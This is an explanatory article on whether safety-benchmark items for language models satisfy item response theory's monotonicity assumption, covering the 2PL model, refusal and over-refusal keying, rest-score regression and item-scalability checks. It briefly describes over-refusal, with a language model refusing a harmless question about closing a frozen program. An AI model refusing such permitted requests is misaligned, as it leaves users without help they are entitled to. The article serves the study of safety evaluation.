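# Do Safety Test Items Follow the Rising Curve That Item Response Theory Assumes?

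## What does item response theory assume about a test item?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for building and scoring tests. Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and other researchers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination use it today. IRT relates a characteristic of the test-taker that nobody can observe directly to the chance of a particular answer on a particular question. AI researchers have applied it to language models, first on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and more recently on safety benchmarks, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. IRT assumes that having more of the hidden characteristic never makes the right answer less likely, which seems obvious for a mathematics exam but is much less obvious for a safety question.

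### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) starts with a table of 0s and 1s. Each row belongs to a test-taker and each column to an item, which is a single question or prompt. A cell holds 1 if the test-taker gave the desired response, the one that earns credit, and 0 if not. An ordinary test score is the sum of a row. IRT uses the row as evidence about a latent trait, written θ (theta), which is an unobserved quantity that all the items are supposed to measure. School testers call it ability, which Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, explains as shorthand for whatever knowledge, skill or other quality the test measures. The trait need not be a skill. In *State of the psychometric methods*, which deals with health questionnaires, it is depression, and a higher θ means more severe depression.

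Most of the work on safety benchmarks discussed here rests on the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the probability P that a test-taker at trait level θ produces the desired response to an item:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Plotting P against θ gives the item's response curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. The difficulty b is the trait level at which P equals one half, so a harder item's curve is further to the right. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises, and the slope at θ = b is a/4.

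For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a test-taker at θ = −1 has a term inside σ of 1.5 × (−1 − 0) = −1.5, so P = 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 1 / 5.48, or 0.18. At θ = 0 the term is zero and P is 0.50. At θ = 1 the term is 1.5 and P is 0.82. Each one-unit increase in θ multiplies the odds of the desired response by about 4.5.

If a changes to −1.5 and b stays the same, the three probabilities become 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18. The item has the same difficulty and separates test-takers just as sharply, but those with less of the trait are now more likely to answer it correctly. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) describes the two curves as mirror images.

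Software estimates θ, a and b together by searching for the values that make the observed responses most probable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts N + 2M unknowns for N test-takers and M items, so 100 test-takers and 50 items give 200 numbers to estimate from 5,000 responses. Once the item parameters have been estimated, evaluators can hold them fixed and place a new test-taker on the same scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this method to score language models that were not part of the original fit.

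The trait is estimated from the same table as the items, so nothing outside the table fixes its scale. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024) point out in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* that any rescaling of θ that keeps test-takers in the same order gives an equally valid model, so distances along the scale have no inherent meaning. The direction of the scale is also a convention. Reversing the sign of every θ, a and b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so whether a curve rises or falls depends on the direction chosen for the scale.

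### Three assumptions

The 2PL formula combines several distinct assumptions. Here, Pⱼ(θ) is the response curve of item j, and xⱼ is a test-taker's score on that item, either 0 or 1.

Item response theory (IRT) first assumes that a single trait determines how likely a test-taker is to give the desired response to an item. Each test-taker i has one number θᵢ, and the probability of the desired response to item j is Pⱼ(θᵢ), whatever else may be true of that test-taker. Psychometricians call this assumption unidimensionality. Real tests rarely meet it exactly. Livingston gives the example of a history test with items on government, technology and the arts, which strictly speaking measures several traits but may come close enough to measuring one for IRT to work.

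Local independence is the claim that the trait accounts for everything the items have in common. Among test-takers with the same θ, the answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another, so the probabilities multiply:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_M | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ) × … × P(x_M | θ)

A test-taker with a 0.82 chance on each of two items should therefore give the desired response to both about 67% of the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that a language model's responses may not be independent even when each prompt starts afresh, as in most evaluations, and the model remembers nothing of the last one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists shared reading passages and shared prompt templates among the common causes of dependence. Shared topics can have the same effect in a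 safety benchmark. If a developer trained a language model especially heavily to refuse questions about poisons, the model will refuse both of two poison prompts more often than its θ predicts.

Monotonicity is the assumption about the direction of the curve:

if θ < θ′, then Pⱼ(θ) ≤ Pⱼ(θ′), for every item j

Item response theory assumes that an item's curve never falls as the trait rises. *Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models* requires only that the curve be nondecreasing, so it may have flat stretches and need not be S-shaped. An item whose curve rises in two jumps with a plateau between them fits the 2PL badly but is still monotone. A model that keeps one trait, local independence and nondecreasing curves but drops the logistic formula is called a monotone homogeneity model. *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor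 Models* treats it as a general form of unidimensionality.

It is easier to make the reverse mistake and miss a curve that rises and then falls. A 2PL curve can only rise throughout or fall throughout. If an item's true curve rises and then falls by a similar amount, the best 2PL fit may be nearly flat, which makes the item look merely uninformative. Detecting the hump requires checks that don't assume a logistic shape.

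Wallmark and colleagues argue that without monotonicity, a single scale can fit the data and still be meaningless. Imagine a test with one mathematics item and one reading item, which draw on different skills. If curves can rise and fall freely, a single scale can hold all four possible patterns of answers, in this order: people who fail both items, those who solve only the mathematics item, those who solve both, and those who solve only the reading item. The mathematics curve rises and then falls. The fit is perfect, but θ means nothing, because moving up the scale sometimes means solving more items and sometimes fewer. Researchers have proposed IRT models without monotonicity, and in several studies these fitted the data better. Wallmark and colleagues regard this as a kind of cheating, because one scale absorbs several traits. By their argument, a falling curve is often a sign that the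 first assumption has failed.

### When logistic models guarantee a rising curve

The 2PL has simpler and richer relatives. The one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination and lets only difficulty vary. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that even a test-taker with very little of the trait gives the desired response, for instance by guessing on a multiple-choice question. A four-parameter model adds a ceiling d below 1, for slips by test-takers at the top. One formula covers them all:

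P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives the 2PL. The slope of the curve is (d − c) × a × s × (1 − s), where s = σ(a(θ − b)). Both s and 1 − s are always positive, and d − c is positive as long as the ceiling lies above the floor, so the slope has the same sign as a. Whichever version an evaluator uses, the curve rises everywhere if a is positive and falls everywhere if a is negative.

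| Item with b = 0 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| a = −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| a = 1.5, floor 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| a = 1.5, floor 0.25, ceiling 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

With a floor or a ceiling, b marks the point where P is halfway between the two limits, rather than where P is one half.

In the 2PL, a higher θ raises the predicted chance of success on an item only if the item's discrimination, a, is positive. Descriptions of the model often omit this condition. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for example, describes the 2PL as a model in which a language model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter does state the condition. The formula also allows negative values, and a teaching module from the National Council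 on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025) gives the range of a as minus infinity to plus infinity. In school testing, a negative value is a warning. According to Baker, it means that the item is badly written or that some misinformation is common among the stronger students.

The fitting procedure determines whether an evaluator ever sees that warning. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, a small number by the standards of human testing. Livingston suggests at least 250 responses per item for the 2PL, and many experts would want more. With so few test-takers, the estimates are unstable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the language models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. The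 figure rose to 68% when they steadied the fit with a log-normal prior on a, which pulls estimates towards plausible values. But a log-normal quantity is always positive, so under that prior no item can come out with a falling curve, whatever the responses look like. The one-parameter model also rules out falling curves, since it assigns every item the same positive slope. Because both kinds of fit assume rising curves, citing those curves as evidence of monotonicity would be circular.

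### From exam candidates to language models

Evaluators apply this to AI by putting language models in the rows and prompts in the columns. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a paper on cultural knowledge in language models, gives each model a separate row and θ for each prompting language, as if the model were a different examinee in Swahili than in English.

A language model replies with text, so a judge has to convert each reply into a 0 or a 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the judge that came with each benchmark, such as string matching for AdvBench, another language model for HarmBench, and a trained classifier for Do-Not-Answer. Judges can affect the data. When the researchers queried the same services again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. On TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a threshold to a similarity score, 25% changed. HarmBench was the only one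 of the eight benchmarks on which adding a floor improved the fit by AIC, one of their criteria, and they suspect that a lenient judge passes some replies that it should fail.

The probability P also needs a slightly different interpretation for language models. For human candidates, Livingston explains a probability of 0.70 as the share of similar test-takers who would answer correctly. A language model can take the same item hundreds of times without learning from it, and if its sampling involves some randomness, evaluators can count how often it gives the desired response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per prompt with that randomness set to zero, so their curves describe differences across a population of language models.

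The next step is keying, which means deciding which response counts as 1. On an arithmetic item, the key is the correct sum. On safety benchmarks, the "correct" response is often a refusal, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*. If a prompt asks for help getting into a stranger's email account, for example, the benchmark gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to real assistance. A second prompt asks how to kill a frozen program on one's own computer, which sounds violent but is harmless. Refusing it is over-refusal, so a benchmark that tests for over-refusal gives 1 to an answer and 0 to a refusal. A language model that refuses everything scores 1 on the first item and 0 on the second, while one that refuses nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

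Rekeying an item replaces P with 1 − P. Since 1 − σ(a(θ − b)) equals σ(−a(θ − b)), the difficulty b stays the same and the discrimination a changes sign. If both items depend on a general readiness to refuse, and the scale runs towards more refusal, the email item's curve rises and the frozen-program item's curve falls. Neither prompt has anything wrong with it, so Baker's diagnosis of a faulty item does not directly apply.

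### Which trait is on the horizontal axis?

For a safety item, "the trait" may mean at least three things, whereas for an exam item its meaning is usually clear.

The trait may be the one fitted from the benchmark itself, which is θ in the two-parameter logistic model (2PL). What it measures depends on the items used to fit it. A set of harmful requests will probably yield something close to refusal strictness, the tendency to refuse whether or not a request is harmful. A mixed set may yield a blend or require several traits. Scores on most items will rise with a fitted trait almost by construction, because the model fits the trait to the pattern the items share.

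It may mean capability, which is general skill at tasks, measured separately from the safety items, for instance by reasoning benchmarks. The fit doesn't use capability, so the curves need not rise with it. Suppose a refusal item follows the curve worked out earlier, P = σ(1.5θ), where θ is refusal strictness. Suppose also, for illustration, that among the language models in the study strictness drops by half a unit for every unit of capability c, so that θ = −0.5c. Then P = σ(−0.75c), and the chance of refusal falls from 0.68 at c = −1 to 0.50 at c = 0 and 0.32 at c = 1, even though the same responses to the same item rise with strictness.

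Or it may mean safety in the ordinary sense, how unlikely a language model is to cause or assist harm when people use it. This is what most readers of a safety score want to know about. The blog version of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* draws a parallel with mathematics, where people care less about the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, than about whether the language model is good at maths. But ordinary safety has no agreed scale to put on the axis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the names of their own factors as summaries of statistical patterns, which further evidence would have to validate. They also warn that reproducing a benchmark score from fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

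Whether a safety item follows the rising curve therefore depends on which trait is meant. The curve for the frozen-program item falls with refusal strictness. It may well rise with capability, if stronger language models are better at recognising that nobody is in danger. It might neither rise nor fall with ordinary safety, since a needless refusal to close a program annoys the user and protects no one.

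## What does a rising curve allow, and how is it checked?

Rising curves justify ranking test-takers by their total scores. Safety leaderboards routinely rank language models this way, so a model that gives the desired response to 180 of 200 prompts places above one that does so for 150. A mathematical result supports this ranking when the items measure one trait, local independence holds and the curves are nondecreasing. The result no longer applies if some curves fall.

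### Why a higher total implies a higher trait

*Two-group classification in latent trait theory* (Grayson, 1988) showed that nondecreasing curves are enough to give the total score a monotone likelihood ratio. This means that for any two totals, such as 3 and 7, the chance of scoring 7 divided by the chance of scoring 3 never falls as θ rises. *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable* (Ünlü, 2007) traces the general result to 1959 and gives a short proof that also covers curves that rise in steps.

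The proof works with odds. Write ξⱼ = Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ) for the odds of the desired response to item j. On a test of two items,

P(total = 1) / P(total = 0) = ξ₁ + ξ₂

P(total = 2) / P(total = 1) = ξ₁ξ₂ / (ξ₁ + ξ₂) = 1 / (1/ξ₁ + 1/ξ₂)

Both ratios grow when either item's odds grow. If neither item's curve falls, a higher θ raises each item's odds or leaves them unchanged, so neither ratio can fall. For longer tests, Ünlü proves the same for every pair of neighbouring totals, then multiplies neighbouring ratios to compare totals further apart. The proof requires the mild condition that every probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

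An evaluator sees the total and has to reason back to θ, which Bayes' theorem allows. For any threshold t, the probability that θ is at least t never falls as the total rises. Psychometricians describe this by saying that a higher total implies a stochastically higher trait. The claim is about groups. A language model with a total of 150 may have a higher θ than one with 155, but the share of models above any threshold is at least as large among those with 155 as among those with 150. Grayson concluded that the best rule for sorting test-takers into two groups, such as those above and below some level of the trait, can rely on the total alone, as a pass mark on a safety benchmark does.

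Even when every curve rises, the guarantee is limited to items scored 0 or 1. Van der Ark and Bergsma (2010), in *A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait*, point out that most well-known models for items with more than two score levels do not imply it, and they prove a weaker version for a broad class of these models. A benchmark whose judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 5 would have to rely on that weaker version. Ünlü reports that when a test measures several traits, test-takers who are higher on every trait still tend to score higher, but a higher score may no longer imply higher traits. In simulations, this failure appeared only with extreme parameter values.

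Rising curves also constrain pairs of items. As Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017), in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, explain, people with more of the trait tend to score higher on every item, so the item scores go up and down together. Under local independence, two items have zero covariance among test-takers with the same θ. Any covariance in the whole group must therefore come from differences in θ:

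Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(Pᵢ(θ), Pⱼ(θ))

If two test-takers are drawn at random and neither curve falls, the one with the higher θ has at least as good a chance on both items. The difference between their probabilities on item i therefore never has the opposite sign to the difference on item j, so the product of the two differences is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance, so the covariance cannot be negative either. A reliably negative covariance means that at least one of the three assumptions is false, but it doesn't identify which.

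### What one falling curve can do

If two items have b = 0, one with a = 1.5 and the other with a = −1.5, then a language model at either θ = −1 or θ = 1 has a 0.82 chance of scoring 1 on one item and a 0.18 chance on the other. The total score has the same distribution at both values of θ, so it carries no information about which value a model has. If half the models are at each value, the covariance between the items is −0.10.

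With three items the damage can be worse. Suppose half of the language models are low on the trait and half are high. Each of the first two items gets the desired response from 20% of the low group and 80% of the high group. The third gets it from 90% of the low group and 10% of the high group. The table shows what share of the language models with each total score belong to the high group. It also shows the results if the first two items rise only from 40% to 60%, and if the evaluator rekeys the third item so that it rises from 10% to 90%.

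| Total | Third item falls, others rise steeply | Third item falls, others rise gently | Third item rekeyed, others rise steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 80% | 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 55% | 16% |
| 2 | 68% | 45% | 84% |
| 3 | 64% | 20% | 99% |

In the steep case, a perfect score is slightly weaker evidence of a high trait level than a score of 2. In the gentle case, the order is completely reversed, even though two of the three items work properly. Rekeying the third item restores the order.

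On a long test, many good items dilute the effect of one bad one. Sijtsma and van der Ark judge that a deep dip in the middle of the scale probably harms the ordering more than a shallow decline at the top. Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma (2015), in *Evaluating manifest monotonicity using Bayes factors*, note that researchers have done little work on how many imperfect items a test can include without undermining the ordering.

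### Which end of the scale is the safe end?

The responses alone cannot determine the signs of θ, a and b. For a language model at θ = 1 and an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the term inside σ is 1.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, so P = 0.68. Reversing all three signs gives −1.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = 0.75, so P is the same. This holds for any values, because (−a)(−θ − (−b)) = a(θ − b).

The likelihood, which the fitting software tries to make as large as possible, is a product with one factor for every cell of the response table:

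L = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ Pᵢⱼ^xᵢⱼ (1 − Pᵢⱼ)^(1 − xᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of test-taker i on item j. Reversing every sign leaves each factor, and therefore L, unchanged. The usual assumption that θ follows a normal distribution centred on zero doesn't settle which signs are right, because that distribution is symmetric. So for every solution that puts the strictest refusers at the top, there is an equally good one that puts them at the bottom.

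The evaluator needs a convention for the scale's direction, and the natural one is to choose the direction in which most items rise. The result then depends on keying and on the mix of items. A benchmark might have 40 requests like the email one and 10 harmless questions like the one about the frozen program, keyed as before. If a general readiness to refuse drives all 50 items, the scale will run towards more refusal and the 10 harmless questions will have negative discriminations. With 10 email requests and 40 frozen-program questions, the same language models, behaving the same way, will get a scale that runs towards less refusal, and the email requests will appear to be the faulty items. With 25 of each, the convention can't settle the direction because neither kind of item is in the majority.

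A negative discrimination therefore means that models that score higher on most of the other items tend to score lower on this one. To conclude that safer models score lower on it, an evaluator needs a reason from outside the table to think that safer models score higher on most of the others.

### Checking a curve with rest scores

Nobody can observe θ, so nobody can plot an item's response curve against it. Psychometricians distinguish latent monotonicity, in which the curve rises with θ, from manifest monotonicity, in which it rises with a score they can compute. One such score is the total, which includes the item being checked. A test-taker with a total of zero must have failed the item, and one with full marks must have passed it, so both ends of the plot are fixed in advance. Junker and Sijtsma, in *Latent and manifest monotonicity in item response models* (2000), also found that for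 some familiar models in which every curve rises, the plot against the total can fall in places, and these false dips get worse as the test gets longer. Plots against the rest score, which leaves out the item, never show such dips under the monotone one-trait model.

The quickest check is the item-rest correlation. An evaluator computes each language model's rest score and correlates it with the 0s and 1s on the item. A clearly negative value warns that the curve may not rise, but a single number can't show the curve's shape. Rest-score regression gives more detail. The evaluator groups the language models by rest score and computes the share of each group that gave the desired response.

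Here is an invented example with 60 language models and a five-item test, so that rest scores run from 0 to 4.

| Rest score | Language models | Desired responses | Share | Best nondecreasing fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The share rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.30. The rise and fall nearly cancel, so the item-rest correlation is only 0.05. An evaluator who looked only at this correlation would call the item uninformative.

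The last column comes from isotonic regression, which finds the nondecreasing curve closest to the data. The method goes up the table and merges neighbouring groups whenever the share falls. The share falls from rest score 2 to rest score 3, so they merge into one group with 18 desired responses out of 28, or 0.64. The share at rest score 4 is lower than that, so it joins them, giving 21 out of 38, or 0.55. This is above the 0.50 in the group below, so the merging stops. The gap between the observed shares and this fit shows how far the item departs from a rising curve.

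Chance could produce some of that gap. The drop from 0.75 to 0.30 is about 2.3 standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence of a real drop if the evaluator had chosen the item in advance, but it would be unremarkable for the worst of several hundred items.

Formal tests take chance into account, but they are better at rejecting monotonicity than at supporting it. In 2013, Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues developed a test based on the fact that latent monotonicity implies monotonicity over the rest score. Under local independence, a significant drop counts against the latent assumption. Finding no significant drop does not show that the assumption holds, since a small sample may fail to reveal one. Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma add that the standard tests use a flat relation between item and score as their null hypothesis. They argue that such a relation is implausible for items designed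 to measure the same thing, and that using it as the null can leave the tests with little power to detect a real drop.

Their alternative is a Bayes factor. The evaluator first assumes that every ordering of the groups is equally likely, so a nondecreasing order across five rest-score groups has a prior probability of 1 in 120. The evaluator then calculates how probable that order is given the responses. If the probability is now above 1 in 120, the data support a rising curve. For the invented item, it is well below. The same method can compare more specific hypotheses, such as "essential monotonicity", which allows drops between neighbouring rest scores but no larger reversals, and a ceiling effect, in which the order holds up to some score and any order is allowed above it.

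*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes summarizing a whole benchmark by its "model inversion rate". The paper ranks language models by overall success, then computes the fraction of single-item comparisons in which the stronger of two models does worse. Some inversions are inevitable. Suppose a stronger model has a 0.82 chance of success on an item and a weaker one has a 0.50 chance. If each tries once, only the weaker one will succeed 9% of the time. The paper reduces this noise by running each model on each item several times.

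### Mokken's H

The scalability coefficient H, which Mokken used in his method for building scales, compares items in pairs. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), give the formula for items i and j as

Hᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / min{pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), pⱼ(1 − pᵢ)}

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of test-takers who give the desired response to each item, and pᵢⱼ is the share who give it on both. The numerator is the covariance, and the denominator is the largest covariance that two items with those difficulties could have.

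Suppose that out of 100 language models, 60 give the desired response to an easy item, 30 to a hard one and 24 to both. The numerator of H is 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06. The denominator is the smaller of 0.42 and 0.12, so H is 0.5. Six models passed the hard item and failed the easy one, which is half the 12 that would be expected to do so if the items were unrelated. If only 12 models had passed both items, H would be −0.5. Truong and colleagues average an item's coefficients over all its partners and treat a low or negative average as a sign of a problem.

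Under the monotone model, every scalability coefficient Hᵢⱼ is zero or higher, for the reason given above for covariances. But positive coefficients don't establish that a curve rises everywhere, since an item's curve can dip locally while the item still correlates positively with the others. Sijtsma and van der Ark looked at 91 recent papers that used Mokken's method and found that 97% reported scalability coefficients, but only 32% reported a check of monotonicity.

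### Letting the discrimination go negative

An evaluator can also fit the 2PL without restricting a and look for negative values. Truong and colleagues flag every item with a < 0 for human review. This check uses all the responses at once, but it would probably miss the humped item in the rest-score table, because a 2PL curve cannot rise and then fall.

If the software forces a to be positive, this check can't detect a falling curve. Suppose an item's true discrimination is −1.5. With the θ values held fixed, the log-likelihood has a single peak as a varies, which here is at a negative value. Among positive values, the fit improves as a approaches zero, so the estimate is zero or, under a log-normal prior, a small positive number. A strongly reversed item then looks like a weak one. A rest-score table made from the raw responses would still show the fall.

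Even an unrestricted estimate of discrimination (*a*) needs a margin of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) notes that a recent neural-network version of IRT for language-model benchmarks, like the methods its developers compared it with, produces only single best estimates. The paper adds uncertainty for ability and difficulty but holds discrimination fixed, which it found necessary for well-calibrated results. It therefore doesn't show how certain we can be that a particular item's *a* is negative.

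Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows how much these checks depend on most questions being sound. They generated responses from 100 simulated language models to 200 questions, drew each question's discrimination at random between −1 and 1, and counted the negative ones as faulty. The 2PL discrimination estimate identified the faulty questions well. Item scalability, correlations between items, reliability measures and a general-purpose anomaly detector did no better than chance. Truong and colleagues conclude that no single detector suits every kind of fault.

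The design of the simulation explains much of this result. About half the questions have falling curves, so each question correlates positively with about half of the others and negatively with the rest, and the total score is almost unrelated to the trait. The 2PL can still separate the questions into two groups. But the likelihood is the same whichever group has the negative slopes, so the method's success must also depend on the convention or starting value that set the direction of the scale. A safety benchmark with similar numbers of harmful and harmless requests could have much the same problem.

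### Comparing items with isotonic regression

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, apply isotonic regression to pairs of items. Their signed isotonic R² takes four steps:

1. For items i and j, find the nondecreasing function of the score on i that best predicts the score on j.
2. Compute R², the share of the variation in j that this function explains.
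3. Attach a plus or minus sign according to whether the two items rise together or move in opposite directions, as measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.
4. Average the results for item i over all the other items. Items with the lowest averages go to a human reviewer first.

For items scored 0 or 1, the coefficient is the squared correlation between the items with its sign restored, because a straight line can fit any function of a predictor with only two values. Pairs with correlations of 0.40 and −0.40 therefore contribute 0.16 and −0.16. The negative figure requires the definition in the paper's appendix, which fits both rising and falling functions and keeps the better one. The definition in the main text allows only nondecreasing functions. The best such fit to a negative association is a flat line, which explains none of the variation, so the pair would contribute zero. An evaluator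 looking for reversed items should use the appendix version.

Hardy and colleagues tested the coefficient on data in which earlier reviewers had already identified the bad items, those with wrong answer keys, faulty grading, ambiguous wording or content outside the intended subject. Three datasets held language models' answers to benchmark questions from high-school mathematics, GSM8K and five subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Two more came from tests taken by people, one with 31 items and 7,780 respondents and the other a science pilot with 20 items and 106 respondents. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

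| Method | High-school maths | GSM8K | MMLU | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² between items | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Mean correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

The new coefficient clearly outperforms the older item-rest and 2PL measures on high-school maths and on the human tests. On GSM8K the methods perform almost equally, and on MMLU the item-rest correlation does slightly better. When items are binary, the new coefficient's advantage over the mean correlation must come from squaring the correlations, which gives more weight to strongly related pairs. The flexibility of isotonic regression can't explain it, since both methods start from the same correlations.

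The researchers also tried the method on samples closer to the usual size of an AI evaluation. In 20 trials per benchmark, they drew 50 respondents and 200 items at random and compared more than a hundred statistics. The signed isotonic R² had an average rank of 12.7, against 19.3 for 2PL discrimination. In a further 5,600 resamples with 8 to 512 items, it was the most robust of the methods that compare items with one another. It is also fast to compute, since the full set of pairwise statistics, apart from one slow type of correlation, took 4 to 22 seconds per benchmark.

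None of the three AI benchmarks tests safety, and the method is harder to apply to refusals. The coefficient flags items that don't fit with the rest, and Hardy and colleagues warn that it may flag too many when a test measures several traits or includes items that are not meant to be monotone. In such cases they suggest applying it within topics. They also expect a single trait to dominate in language models because all of them learn by predicting internet text, whatever training comes afterwards. Refusal depends much more on that later training, so the argument is weaker for safety items. The coefficient also doesn't show why an item scored low, so a sound over-refusal question could be flagged alongside a question with the wrong answer key.

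### Few language models and many items

All of these checks need more test-takers than AI evaluations usually have. Suppose an item's true item-rest correlation is 0.15, which is weak but positive. With 50 language models, the standard error is about 0.14, so the estimate will be negative roughly 15% of the time. In a benchmark of 1,000 such items, about 150 would wrongly appear to have falling curves. With 192 language models, the largest number in the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the rate would be about 2%. These rates hold only if the language models are independent, and Truong and colleagues point out that many share training data and architectures, which makes the effective sample smaller.

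Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested IRT estimation on simulated data, where the true parameters are known. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks, generated response tables under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true parameters with four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, averages over an assumed distribution of θ. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many samples of plausible parameter values, and variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation. The fourth tool was a neural network. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they examined whether each tool could run, how well it handled larger tables, and how reliable its rankings, predictions and item parameter estimates were.

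The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled up could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or when the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. Non-normal distributions are common in AI evaluations, where capabilities may be skewed or clustered. A negative discrimination from a fast estimator and a small set of language models is therefore a reason to examine the item, while a positive one is only weak evidence that the item's curve rises. Agreement between two estimation tools, or between two halves of the language models, would be better evidence either way.

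### Should evaluators enforce monotonicity or test it?

Wallmark and colleagues argue that IRT models should always enforce monotonicity because θ can lose its meaning without it, as in their example of the mathematics and reading items. On this view, measurement requires monotonicity by definition.

Tijmstra, Hoijtink and Sijtsma treat monotonicity as a hypothesis that can be false for a given item. They argue that justifying an IRT model requires data that positively support monotonicity, not just a test that fails to reject it. They also suggest that missing a violation may be worse than a false alarm, because it leads to untrustworthy estimates, while a false alarm leads a researcher to give up a usable model.

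The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can require rising curves even if some items don't follow them in the data. A researcher can enforce monotonicity so that θ has a clear meaning, and then check whether the items fit. The model that Wallmark and colleagues propose also allows for reversed items. It prevents a curve from changing direction, but it includes a parameter for each item that can make the whole curve fall. All of these parameters were positive on the Swedish university admission test that they studied, though they caution that other data may differ.

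The main risk is enforcing the assumption of a rising curve without checking it. For safety items, the check should come first and use the raw responses, because a rest-score table requires no fitted θ and no assumption about the sign of a. The evaluator does need to know whether a higher rest score means safer or less safe behavior, and so has to examine the scoring keys and the mix of items before interpreting any fall in the curve.

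## Do items in ability benchmarks have rising curves?

Rising curves are most plausible on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, because the correct answer depends on facts or logic and a more skilled language model should reach it more often. Most items in these benchmarks seem to have rising curves. The exceptions are useful because their causes are easier to trace than the causes of falling curves on safety items.

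### How common are falling curves?

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, argue that no single ability score can rank language models consistently. They fitted the 2PL to the responses of 112 models to 3,000 questions from ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They let the discrimination take either sign, and many questions had values that were negative or close to zero. For 42.5% of the questions, the fitted curve predicts that practically all models will be right or practically all will be wrong, but the models were unanimous on only 2.7%. Models with higher overall accuracy often missed questions that weaker models had answered correctly.

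A few scattered failures are enough to produce the mismatch over unanimity, so it doesn't show that any curve falls. Suppose every model has a 0.95 chance of answering a question correctly. A well-fitted curve would predict near-unanimous success, but the chance that all 112 models succeed is 0.95¹¹², or about 0.3%.

Stronger models can also miss items that weaker ones solve even if every curve rises. Yao and colleagues take the questions that the weaker of two models answered correctly and compute the share that the stronger one missed. They reason that this share should be close to zero if one ranking holds for every item. That would be true if each model always passed the items below its level and always failed those above it. But IRT gives each model only a probability of passing an item, so some of these misses are inevitable. For example, a model with a 0.82 chance on every item will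 miss about 18% of the items that a weaker one solves.

The negative discriminations are more direct evidence, but Yao and colleagues plot them without margins of error, and with 112 models some will be negative by chance. The results for ASDiv, a collection of school arithmetic problems, also look suspect. Average accuracy was only about 4%, probably because the scoring rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, the slopes for ASDiv items would mainly reflect which few models used the right format, rather than how well the models do arithmetic.

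Another of their comparisons suggests that few curves fall steeply. A one-parameter model, with the same slope for every question, reproduced 81.09% of the responses used to fit it. Giving each question its own slope raised this only to 81.57%. If many curves fell steeply, separate slopes should have helped much more. The measure is coarse, since it counts only whether each predicted probability was on the correct side of one half.

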